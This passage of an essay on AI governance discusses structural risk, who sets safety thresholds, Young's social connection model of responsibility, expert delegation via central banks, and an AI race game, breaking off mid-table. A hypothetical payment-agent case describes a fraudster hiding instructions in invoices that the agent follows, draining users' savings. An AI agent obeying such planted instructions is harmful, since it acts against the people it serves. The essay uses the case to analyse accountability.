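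Jasanoff does not want to abolish these methods, and it would be odd to, given how much climate campaigners owe to climate models. She wants to add "technologies of humility", by which she means habits and procedures for dealing with what experts can't predict. She proposes four points of focus, which would change the government's inquiry into the computing company as follows:

- *Framing.* Officials would first settle what the problem is, with the public's help. They may be worried about reliable service, or about a private firm gaining a hold over public administration, and the two call for different remedies.
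- *Vulnerability.* A small hospital that can't afford to switch supplier would describe its own dependence, instead of appearing in the analysis as a category of customer.
- *Distribution.* People would discuss who gains and who pays while the company is still planning its data centres, and not after it has built them.
- *Learning.* After a serious outage the company might see a technical fault and its customers might see the result of having nowhere else to go. The inquiry would weigh both accounts.

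Governments have been reluctant to keep up such inquiries. Jasanoff notes that Europe briefly debated and then dropped a "fourth hurdle", which would have added social and economic effects to the assessment of biotechnology. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which arguably had a duty to study such effects. Jasanoff also admits that opening decisions to the public can sharpen disputes instead of resolving them.

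Her most useful example for thinking about AI involved no official process. In 1998 a small seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, named the technique "Terminator" after the film and ran a worldwide campaign that made Monsanto back down. The campaign was about who would control seed, and it succeeded before the technique had harmed any farmers. This supports Winner's advice that people concerned with justice should argue about it directly.

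### Three pictures of AI's future

Jasanoff later used the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable technological future that institutions act on. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) extends the idea to feared futures. It compares three manifestos, one from each of three camps in the AI debate, by how their writers imagine the future, whose interests they put first, how they see technology, and how much room they leave for human choice.

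Oldenburg and Papyshev chose *The Problem* (2025) to represent the camp concerned with existential risk. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments intervene, and that wants a worldwide "off switch" for its development. Because everyone loses together in this scenario, *The Problem* contains little about how the gains and losses from AI fall on different groups in the meantime. Oldenburg and Papyshev also think it favours central coordination by experts.

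In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen imagines markets and technology solving every material problem. He treats public oversight only as an obstacle and assumes that growth will reach everyone. In its 2022 research philosophy, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants marginalised communities to shape technology and be free to refuse it. DAIR treats talk of extinction as a distraction, so it has little to offer on dangers that have not hurt anyone yet.

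Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, since each camp presents AI's path as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This seems too broad. A warning that something will happen unless people act implies that they can act, and by this standard almost every warning would be deterministic. The comparison also rests on a single text per camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't show how such visions reach policymakers. It does show that MIRI and DAIR, who agree on little else, both allow for not building the technology at all. MIRI reaches that position by arguing from risk, although Winner thought the word inclined people to let an activity go on.

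Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer a "pragmatic" approach, in which governments collect evidence of what AI actually does and adjust their rules. They acknowledge the objection that this may come too late to prevent a catastrophe. It may also come too late to limit concentrated power, because a company with enough influence can block new rules even when there is evidence for them. Waiting for harm to appear also leaves the burden of proof on the critics.

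### Who sets the acceptable level

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute defend the traditional risk analysis that Winner attacked, and want it applied to AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They focus on the risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody has to act. They argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts set these thresholds for earlier technologies in the United States, but that AI companies now set their own, citing a supposed arms race with China and the fear of extinction as reasons to hurry.

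In older safety engineering, a developer might have to show that a protective system fails less than once per thousand times it is needed. AI companies instead offer assurances that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the term. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", because the companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its requirements.

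Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk, and that a society which lets experts decide what is acceptable is moving toward autocracy. But Winner names Starr, as an advocate of nuclear power, among those with most to gain from talk of risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accept that much danger in ordinary life. This closely resembles Mobil's argument about bathtubs. Wynne's account of officials who dismissed the public's questions about nuclear power also fits badly with the claim that past thresholds came from broad democratic deliberation.

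Even so, Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a public body that sets a numerical threshold is easier to hold to account than a company that writes its own standard. They also rely on the claim that AI's abilities are largely unproven, which has become less plausible, but the question of who sets the threshold does not depend on it. Their remedy works best where people can count failures, and nobody can state how many failures per thousand would make a private company's hold over a ministry acceptable.

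"Safety" may narrow a debate as "risk" does. Tech Policy Press published a comparison with US policing, drawing on the work of the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless" violence, meaning white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made the "lawful" violence of the police seem legitimate, so reformers improved police procedure instead of challenging the violence itself. People who object to how AI companies use data and labour may likewise be left with nothing to demand except better audits.

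### When criticism becomes a decoy

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, take this worry furthest. They argue that much criticism of AI helps the industry, whether or not anyone intends it, by keeping attention on the technology while a small network of companies, investors and officials gathers control of chips, data centres and capital. They call the topics that distract in this way "decoys" and describe five: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, how it will disrupt work, how to make it safe, and how to regulate it.

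On safety, they object that companies present themselves as the best guardians against extinction, and that the people judging this danger will suffer least from AI's other effects. On regulation, they note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI developers. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, they warn that such rules can favour established companies, especially when those companies help write them.

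Vertesi and colleagues are suspicious even of public participation. They argue that people who help design a system get a say in its details but also lend support to the idea that it is inevitable. This is a problem for Jasanoff's remedy, although she wanted the public involved from the earliest stage, including inside companies.

Almost anything can count as a decoy. Vertesi and colleagues include research on biased algorithms and on suicides linked to chatbots, though they agree that these harms are terrible. If attention to a harm helps the industry, and ignoring it presumably does too, we can't use the charge to tell good criticism from bad. They do name some remedies that they think reach the real problem, including higher taxes on capital gains and stronger enforcement of competition law. This implies that we could test a remedy by whether it would change who holds the money and the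 infrastructure. The government's inquiry into the computing company would fail this test if it recommended backup servers and pass if it recommended a break-up, and a risk assessment could lead to either recommendation.

Vertesi and colleagues don't measure whether attention to safety has reduced support for taxes or competition law. Someone alarmed by a dangerous AI system might well also want its owner to have less power.

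## The defence: a structural view holds more people responsible

Defenders of the structural view think it helps people hold the owners of dangerous AI systems responsible. If a harm is labelled an "accident" or "misuse", people look for an engineer or a culprit and have little reason to ask what the chief executive had promised investors, or why the legislature had passed no law on testing. Anyone who explains the harm by the incentives behind it has to ask those questions, because executives and legislators set the incentives.

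Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant roughly this when they called safety a political challenge. They wrote that within a country, the biggest obstacle to changing the pressures on companies is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Somebody decides how much money regulators get. Between countries, they thought an agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations. Engineers could supply little of this beyond the monitoring. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted people to start early, "at a time of relative calm and stability", so that nobody would have to argue about procedure once the danger was close. This is nearly the opposite of the emergency talk that critics found among commentators in 2023.

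Their appeal to social scientists and historians is a little less reassuring. They wanted these scholars because many study how climate change, segregation and war can come about "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them". Segregation is an awkward example because American legislators wrote it into law, although neighbourhoods can also divide by race even when most residents have only mild preferences about their neighbours. A historian who studies the whole structure will find those legislators, but may not look for them if the aim is to explain an outcome that nobody wanted.

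A more recent version of the defence concerns people who use AI. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects to proposals for carbon labels that would let users pick energy-efficient AI products, and to calculations of how much energy people waste by thanking a chatbot. It also objects to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, because the notice leaves the checking to users. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado want "structural remedies" instead, such as compensation, product recalls and new laws, so for them "structural" means that companies and governments have to act. They still hold some users responsible, and think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented. But they argue that the public has limited attention, so talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of collective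 action. Their evidence comes from studies of the climate debate, so applying it to AI is only a plausible analogy.

### Whether "accident" or "structural" lets people off

David Krueger's post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* is largely an argument about blame. Krueger objected that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who research, develop and deploy the technology. "They should have known better", Krueger wrote, and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also rejected "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but argued that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Krueger expected that, without regulation, companies would release AI recklessly and ignore the costs to everyone else.

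Krueger called this kind of risk structural, yet the explanation describes people with motives and would pass most of the checks for depoliticization. The disagreement in the comments was about wording. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, couldn't see how "accident" absolved anyone, since people often get blamed for accidents. He noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests no one is at fault.

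Rohin Shah replied that "structural" is the word that lets people avoid blame, but he applied this only to cases where a company releases a product. He agreed that in other cases "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. Krueger called Shah's reply a good point and could see a rhetorical argument against the structural framing, but still thought the framing often described reality better. Krueger worried that without it, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

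Shah and Krueger can both be right, since Shah was talking about what listeners infer about fault and Krueger about what would prevent the harm. A writer could make both points by naming the pressure and then the company that gave in to it. Commenters also tried stronger words, such as "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger warned that a machine-learning researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the word referred to somebody else. All of this is the intuition of a few people in one comment thread, none of whom had tested how readers react.

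### Young's social connection model

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) examined the same difficulty in the clothing trade. In one of her examples, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines through an American importer. The importer dealt with a Philippine exporter, the exporter with a local contractor, and the contractor with small factories that gave some of the sewing to home workers. Wages often came to less than six per cent of the retail price. If someone complained about conditions, the factory owner could say that competitors would undercut anyone who paid more, and the retailer could say that it didn't own the factory. Developers who blame an AI race make much the same excuse as the factory owner.

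Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the *liability model*. Under this model, people and companies are responsible for a harm if they caused it voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Young keeps this model, and writes that managers who break labour law and the thugs they hire to beat workers deserve punishment. She also blames governments that let sweatshops operate, although she allows that some poor countries face severe constraints. But the liability model doesn't cover the retailers and shoppers at the far end of the supply chain, who break no law and never meet the workers.

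Young proposes the *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. In the sweatshop case, punishing the thugs does not remove the retailer's responsibility. This responsibility is more like a teacher's for a class than a defendant's for a crime, because it mainly concerns what people should do next. They can meet it only by acting together. Young also wants people to judge conditions that everyone treats as normal. A court usually asks whether someone departed from accepted practice, but in a sweatshop the accepted practice is often the problem.

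Her definition of structural injustice, unlike most definitions of structural risk, requires that somebody gains. The injustice exists when people's combined actions threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while enabling others to dominate or giving them abundant resources. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples are dangers that all sides would be better off avoiding, and a writer who has only such dangers in mind has little reason to look for people who gain.

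Shared responsibility need not be equal. In her book *Responsibility for Justice*, which appeared in 2011, after her death, Young gives four parameters for working out what each person should do. Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, and a review of *Responsibility for Justice* explain them as follows:

- *Power* is how much influence someone has over the process that produces the injustice.
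- *Privilege* is how well off someone is within the process, and so how easily they can change their habits. Middle-class shoppers can do more than poor ones.
- *Interest* is how much someone stands to gain from change. Sweatshop workers have the most to gain, so Young gives them a share of the responsibility too.
- *Collective ability* is how well people can organise with others, for example through a union or a student group.

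Young calls the result political responsibility, and by politics she means people engaging with each other in public to organise their common life justly. Her chapter on global justice ends by asking citizens for "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation" and concerted public pressure, so her structural explanation of sweatshops does not take them out of politics. But Young was writing about clothes and housing, and whether her model also keeps AI's effects political depends on how it applies to a particular case.

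### A model released early

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that pays bills and moves money for its users. The safety team has planned eight weeks of tests. In the second week a rival announces a similar agent, and the chief executive, who is about to raise money from investors, cuts the tests to three weeks. The board agrees, and no law requires any tests. After the release a fraudster hides instructions in ordinary-looking invoices. The agent follows them, and several thousand people lose their savings.

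On an accident reading, the agent failed to tell an invoice from an order. The engineers who trained it are responsible and should train it better. On a misuse reading, the fraudster is responsible. The police should make an arrest, and the company should look for ways to keep criminals out.

On a bare structural reading, competition shortened the tests. If this company had waited, its rival would have released an equally weak agent and the rival's customers would have lost their savings. On this reading, no one in particular is responsible, and the remedy is "better coordination" by unnamed people.

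Each of these readings is accurate but incomplete. A reading based on Young would begin with liability. The fraudster is guilty, and the chief executive and the board may be liable too if they knew what the missing five weeks were for. But if every company in the industry tests for about three weeks, a court might find that this one did nothing unusual. Young would then ask whether the industry's habit is acceptable, and what each person connected to the release could do before the next one.

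| Who | Their position | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and board | Most power over this release, and they profit from it | Restore the eight weeks and offer rivals a common minimum |
| The rival's executives | The same power and the same pressure | Accept the common minimum |
| Investors | Privileged, with power over funding | Make finished tests a condition of their money |
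| Legislators | Power over every company at once | Require tests by law and pay for inspectors |
| Banks | Power over what an agent may do with an account | Cap the sums an untested agent can move |
| Safety staff | Little power alone, more as a group | Refuse together to approve unfinished tests |
| Users who lost money | The strongest interest, little power | Organise, sue and give evidence to legislators |

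The investigators of the Uber crash did something similar on a small scale, but they listed the causes of a single crash. Young's questions would also cover people who had no part in this release but could influence the next one.

The table also shows a weakness in Young's parameters. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) points out that people with the most power and privilege often have the least interest in change, as with countries that export fossil fuels, and Young does not explain how to weigh one parameter against another. Here the investors could do a great deal but have little reason to, while the users have strong reasons to act but few means of doing so.

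Young also leaves out anyone who takes no part in the process. Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, thinks this is a mistake, because a bystander who could help end an injustice may have a duty to do so, as a passer-by has a duty to rescue a drowning child. A foreign government whose citizens don't use the agent, but whose laboratories could test it, would be such a bystander.

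Godoy raises the different problem of who decides what the injustice is. He cites a ban on child labour in the 1990s, backed by the United Nations' labour agency, that left many children without income overnight and drove some into sex work or more dangerous workplaces. Legislators who banned payment agents without asking anyone might similarly hurt disabled people who depend on those agents to manage their money.

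### Whether looking forward wipes the slate clean

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that Young separates responsibility from guilt too sharply. If this kind of responsibility is only about the future, nobody can blame people afterwards for failing to meet it. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, draw out three consequences, which are easy to see in the case of the payment agent.

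If the legislators do nothing and a second agent loses even more money a year later, it would be inconsistent to say that they had weighty reasons to act the first time but that ignoring those reasons makes no difference now. It would also be unfair to ask as much of a company that had kept its eight weeks of tests as of one that had cut them. And people have little incentive to act today if they know that others will forgive every past failure. Barry and Ferracioli suspect that if Young's model did hold people to account for past failures, it would end up close to the liability model it was meant to supplement.

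Young has a partial answer, because she still holds people liable for direct harm. That applies more clearly to the chief executive than to the legislators, who only failed to act. She also wrote that people "can and should be criticised" for doing too little or for making matters worse. Beck reasonably asks why this criticism can never amount to blame.

Her other, practical reason for avoiding blame is that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse, and in a complicated system they will always find someone. Bensinger's researcher who doesn't feel reckless suggests that she had a point. Barry and Ferracioli reply that campaigners against sweatshops succeeded partly because they blamed Nike by name, and that the public pays more attention to harms it can trace to particular companies than to severe poverty in general. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice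 and the Emotions*, also argues that Young's model is less effective than its influence would suggest. Sweatshops and poverty differ in more than whether there is a particular company to blame, so this evidence doesn't prove that blame works better, but it does count against avoiding blame as a rule.

Beck would amend Young's account so that people can deserve blame for doing nothing about an unjust system or for making it worse, but not merely for being connected to it, since nobody can avoid that. Beck's example is a very powerful person who spends heavily on lobbying for policies that hurt the poor. The AI counterpart would be a chief executive who pays lobbyists to defeat a law on testing and then says that competition left no choice. The amendment means giving up Young's claim that political responsibility and blame are entirely separate, but not much else in her account.

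### Whether everyone's duty is nobody's

The other worry is that when thousands of people share responsibility, none of them will feel it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, as Godoy recalls, BP, Transocean and Halliburton each blamed the others. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, whose work Young drew on, saw a more serious case in Germany after 1945, when some people said that all Germans were guilty of Nazi crimes. Arendt wrote that "where all are guilty, nobody is", and thought that such claims helped those who had committed the crimes.

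Arendt also rejected the "cog theory", her name for the view that officials were replaceable parts of a system and so bore no personal responsibility for what the state did. In Beck's account, she thought a court should consider the system as part of the circumstances, which may reduce a person's guilt but cannot transfer it to the system. She said this about people living under a dictatorship. An executive in a democracy, who can delay a release and lose nothing worse than money or a job, has a much weaker excuse.

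The executive's most likely defence is that someone else would have released the agent anyway. Barry and Ferracioli have a good reply, borrowed from negligence and criminal law. Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it. The house would have burned down even without Alice's fire, but the law still holds both women liable.

The two fires also meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk, since stopping Alice alone would not have saved the house. Yet both women are plainly at fault, so Google DeepMind's safety paper was wrong to treat structural risks as ones in which no single agent is at fault.

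In *Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* (2018), Elizabeth Kahn uses the example of a firework display to explain what any one person has to do. The organisers may hold the display, but they have to take precautions. If someone is hurt despite these, it would be wrong to blame the organisers in the way we would blame organisers who took none. Kahn thinks that people who are likely to go on contributing to an unjust structure are in a similar position. They usually can't stop contributing without withdrawing from society, and their withdrawal would hardly help the victims. They can instead be morally required to take steps towards forming a group capable of changing the structure, which the political philosopher Stephanie Collins had earlier called a duty to "collectivize".

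On this view the duty belongs to each person, and others can check whether that person has met it. A safety engineer who tries to get colleagues to refuse together has met the duty, even if the company releases the agent anyway. A chief executive who says in interviews that the industry needs common standards, but never proposes one to a rival or a legislator, has not met it. Kahn admits that a full account would have to address people who face many injustices at once and can work on only a few. The duty is hardest to meet between countries, where there may be no parliament or court to take over once people have organised.

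### Named people and named powers

A structural explanation can widen responsibility or dissolve it, depending a good deal on where the writer stops tracing causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do both in one article. Their account of the Uber crash traces the causes from the car to the company's chief executive, giving the reader more people to question. Their remark about jobs mentions no employers, and no legislators who tax wages and machines at different rates.

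Young wanted to widen responsibility, but she could also stop tracing it too soon. In her book she imagines Sandy, a single mother who can't find a home she can afford, although no landlord or estate agent has treated her notably badly. Barry and Ferracioli object that Sandy's situation was largely the result of politicians' decisions about how much to spend on social housing and whether investors could keep homes empty. Young judged Sandy's landlords by ordinary standards of good behaviour, found nothing wrong, and so placed the fault in the structure, when much of it lay with the people who had power over that structure.

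Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, thinks that much writing on this subject makes the related mistake of treating structures mainly as constraints, as if change could come only from outside them. The people under the constraint also help keep it in place. In the payment agent case, the chief executive is under pressure from the rival and, by releasing early, puts the rival under the same pressure.

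A writer who says that competition made a company release its agent early has given a reason, but should also say who could have made it easier for the company to wait. In this case investors, legislators and banks could have, each by a different means. If the writer looks for anyone with that power and finds nobody, the outcome may really have been beyond anyone's control, but calling it "structural" doesn't establish that.

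## The case for leaving some of these decisions to experts

Critics and defenders of the term "structural risk" mostly assume that taking a decision out of politics is a loss. Many economists disagree, and their reasoning helped persuade governments around the world to make central banks independent. They argue that even with sensible voters, elected governments face temptations they would rather not face, and that voters gain when a government gives up control over some decisions.

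### How a government gains by tying its hands

The standard example is inflation. Suppose unions and employers believe a government's promise of stable prices and agree on small pay rises. Before an election, the government cuts interest rates. Prices rise faster than the pay deals assumed, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, and firms hire more people in time for the vote. But unions and employers have learned from past elections to expect the cut, so they agree on larger pay rises at the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, because once people have acted on a promise, the government does better by breaking it.

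In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) use two equations to show why an official can have a stronger reason than a politician to fight inflation. Let *e* be a policymaker's effort against inflation, *x* the effort the public expected, *w* the effort spent on labour-market policy and *θ* the policymaker's ability. The result on prices is *θ* + *e*. The result on jobs is *θ* + *w* − (*e* − *x*), because only unexpected inflation creates jobs. Voters who care equally about both get the sum, 2*θ* + *w* + *x*, which does not depend on *e* because they lose in jobs whatever they gain in stable prices. A politician judged on the sum therefore has no reason to fight inflation. The public foresees this, so *x* falls to zero and voters end up worse off than if the politician could have made a binding promise. An official judged only on prices still has a reason to make the effort,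 so the public can expect it.

Alesina and Tabellini then ask which other tasks suit officials, who want a reputation for competence, and which suit politicians, who want votes. Officials do better where a task needs rare technical skill and the public's goals are stable. They also do better where a small group has a lot at stake, because a lobby can legally help a politician with campaign money but would have to bribe an official. Politicians do better where the public's goals shift, or where a policy creates losers who need compensation. For example, a politician is more likely than an official to find a way to pay people whose land a new highway crosses, even if the official might build a better highway.

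In practice, politicians choose what to delegate for their own reasons. Alesina and Tabellini predict that politicians will hand over risky tasks, to shift the blame for failure, and keep tasks that attract campaign contributions. Burnham's explanation of why Labour gave up control of interest rates fits the first prediction.

### What central banks and nuclear regulators have achieved

Evidence from central banks mostly supports the theory. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied 155 countries between 1972 and 2023. Countries that already want low inflation may be the ones that reform, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they used pressure from reforming neighbours to isolate reforms that a country's own economy had not prompted. After these reforms, the money supply outgrew the economy by less, and inflation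 stayed closer to announced targets. The method would fail if neighbours also shared other causes of falling inflation, such as cheaper imports.

The effects were significant in democracies but not in autocracies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that independence works simply by keeping politics out. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to democracies being more open about monetary policy and holding the central bank to account.

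In *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, whose members included a former governor of the Bank, credited independence with much of Britain's low inflation since 1997, though it thought globalisation had helped. The committee also blamed the Bank for part of the high inflation after 2021, because the Bank had relied on inadequate forecasting models and its officials tended to think alike.

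The committee was also worried by how far the Bank's job had grown. Ministers had asked it to consider climate change and other matters alongside inflation. The Bank had also bought so many bonds to support the economy that its balance sheet grew from about five per cent of national income to about fifty. Taxpayers would cover any losses, under a contract that the Treasury had not published. The purchases were meant to help meet the inflation target, but they committed public money much as a spending decision would. The committee warned of a "democratic deficit" and wanted Parliament to review the Bank every five years. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, would go further and allow sanctions against a central bank that misses its objectives.

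Nuclear safety is closer to what people want from an AI regulator, but the evidence is thinner. Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members serve fixed terms and include no more than three from one party. Official studies have attributed no public deaths to radiation from a US commercial reactor, but serious accidents are so rare that this proves little, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened under the new regulator. In Japan the safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a Japanese parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. This is a good reason to separate regulators from an industry's promoters, but not necessarily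 from elected politicians.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also made a choice that looks political. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without giving a number. In 1986 the commissioners adopted safety goals, one of which was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. They invited public comment, but no legislator had to vote on the figure. An engineer can estimate whether a reactor meets that goal, but Chauncey Starr thought technologists should leave the choice of such goals to society.

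Such agencies are now less independent. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, the central bank (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The dissenting justices counted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies affected, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts, reasoning much as critics of depoliticization do, wrote that officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to the president, "and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could lead to oppression. Putting a decision back into politics can mean giving it to one elected person, which Congress had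 designed the nuclear commission to prevent.

### Why AI might need the same treatment

People who fear a catastrophe from AI have further reasons to want experts in charge. Suppose a company's testers find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Few legislators could judge the finding. A public debate would tell attackers what to ask the model, and a vote might take months, while the company plans to release the model next week. An agency with its own scientists and the power to stop a release could act in time. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, likewise think ordinary deliberation is poorly equipped for AI's speed and complexity.

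Time inconsistency applies here as well. A government can promise to block any model that fails its tests, but if a popular model fails shortly before an election, and a foreign rival is about to release a similar one, ministers will want to make an exception. Companies that expect the exception have less reason to prepare for the tests.

Another argument is that almost everyone opposes human extinction, while people disagree along party lines about wages and monopoly. In the comments under *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a reader wanted to reserve "misuse" for people who do "unsavory things" with an AI that obeys them. Krueger replied that people should distinguish such things from human extinction and focus on extinction, because the lesser harms easily become "too political, making coordination harder".

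Krueger, who wanted developers to take more of the blame, was not asking for government by experts. But a coalition that stays together by not discussing who owns AI has excluded ownership from its agenda. It is also unclear what counts as "unsavory". In the same thread, Rob Bensinger worried that developers without enough moral humility might damage humanity's long-term prospects with AI that did what they intended. The coordination Krueger hoped for could also include giving up dangerous technologies indefinitely. That would cost some companies much of their value, so any attempt to do it would become political.

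The comparison with central banks also has a serious weakness, because an AI agency's performance would be harder to judge. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see how a central bank is doing. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard because outsiders judge their ability by the results. A year without an AI catastrophe would look the same whether the agency had been careful or lucky, and secrecy would hide much of the other evidence.

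The outsiders best able to judge the agency would often work for the companies it regulated, and the agency's own staff might hope to work there too. Alesina and Tabellini mention this "revolving door" as a way to influence experts without an illegal bribe. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation often comes to serve the regulated industry, because a few firms care intensely about the rules while each voter has only a small stake in them.

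### Opening a choice up or closing it down

In *Opening up or closing down?*, science-policy scholar Andy Stirling distinguishes between appraisals that open up the wider debate about a technology and appraisals that close it down. Both experts and the public can do either. A panel of scientists closes the debate down by delivering one recommendation, and opens it up by explaining which option does best under which assumptions. A citizens' panel under pressure to reach a consensus can close it down just as firmly.

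Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, explains why calculation can settle some questions and not others. If people are confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, they face *risk* in the strict sense, and calculation helps a good deal. Under *uncertainty* they can list the outcomes but have no firm basis for probabilities. Under *ambiguity* they disagree about what counts as harm, and may still disagree after the event. Under *ignorance* they don't know what could happen.

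The nuclear commission's goal treats accidents as risk in the strict sense. Loss of control over an advanced AI is, at best, a case of uncertainty. One company running most of a country's offices is a case of ambiguity. Its shareholders and the people it replaced could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether it was a harm, so better forecasting would not make it a question for experts.

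Stirling also argues for openness on safety grounds. People outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice warning signs about the ozone layer, "mad cow" disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals. This only partly weakens the case for secrecy about AI, because none of those dangers involved attackers who could learn from the publicity. Stirling proposes that experts and the public map alternative paths and the political implications of each, before an openly political decision is made.

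In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) proposes a procedure for AI in this spirit. It has a "coordinative" space where participants set the rules, a "communicative" space where they argue over what an AI system means for people, and a "decision" space where somebody decides and answers for the decision. Fourie wants officials to consider what AI could enable people to do, as well as its risks. By Fourie's count, only one of the six problems that the European Commission set out to solve with its AI Act concerned missed benefits. Fourie reports no results from using the procedure, and it is meant for policymakers, who would presumably choose whom to invite.

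Carvão and colleagues offer a quicker option, a software tool that scores how strongly a proposed AI policy emphasises each of five goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy. The tool makes no recommendation, but a legislator could use it to notice that a safety bill contains almost nothing on antitrust. Carvão and colleagues accept that no such scoring is neutral, so they publish their criteria for others to dispute.

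### Who should decide about races, jobs and ownership

This disagreement shrinks considerably if the public decides the ends and experts choose the means. Alesina and Tabellini suggest this division where public preferences change, and their example is the inflation target that British ministers set for the Bank of England. The boundary between ends and means moves, as it did when the Bank bought bonds and when the nuclear commissioners chose their own safety goals. Legislators therefore need a fixed date to review what they have delegated, like the five-yearly review proposed for the Bank.

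This arrangement suits some decisions in the AI race. If a legislature decides that companies must pass tests before releasing powerful models, an agency can write the tests, update them and check compliance. An independent agency would also find it easier to refuse exceptions. The arrangement is less suited to deciding how much danger to accept to stay ahead of another country. Alesina and Tabellini would leave foreign policy to politicians because the public's aims change with events, as they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and officials with a fixed mission would keep pursuing the old aims.

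Decisions about job loss are the least suited to delegation. Economists can forecast which jobs will go, but letting them go makes some people richer and others poorer. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, an official who has to maximise total output pays the losers nothing. Politicians may not do much better. When a politician in the model divides a cake among three voters, two get half each and the third gets nothing, because two votes win the election. Workers who lose their jobs to AI could be in the third voter's position. An official could protect them by following a rule about fair shares, but somebody would first have to make the political decision about what is fair.

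The theory gives reasons for and against leaving decisions about concentrated power to experts. A few companies have an enormous amount at stake, and in such cases Alesina and Tabellini prefer an official whom campaign money can't reach. They also predict that politicians will be reluctant to hand over such decisions, for the same reason. But people disagree about how much private power is too much, and an agency able to break up an AI company would hold a lot of power itself. Legislators could set the limit and leave enforcement to an independent body. That is now harder in the United States, because Rebecca Slaughter, the official who lost her job in the Supreme Court case, sat on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

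## Is the AI race a structure or a set of choices?

Politicians can decide how much danger to accept to stay ahead in AI only if it is possible to accept less. Companies and governments often say it isn't, because a careful developer would lose to a careless one. Critics reply that the race exists largely because powerful people keep saying there is one. A simple model from game theory shows how either side could be right.

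### Two labs and a penalty

Suppose two labs are each building a more powerful model and must choose between testing it carefully and going fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both go fast, neither gains on the other and both sell badly tested products, so each gets 2. If only one goes fast, it takes most of the market and gets 4, and the careful lab gets 1.

| A lab's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
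|---|---|---|
| The lab is careful | 3 | 1 |
| The lab goes fast | 4 | 2 |

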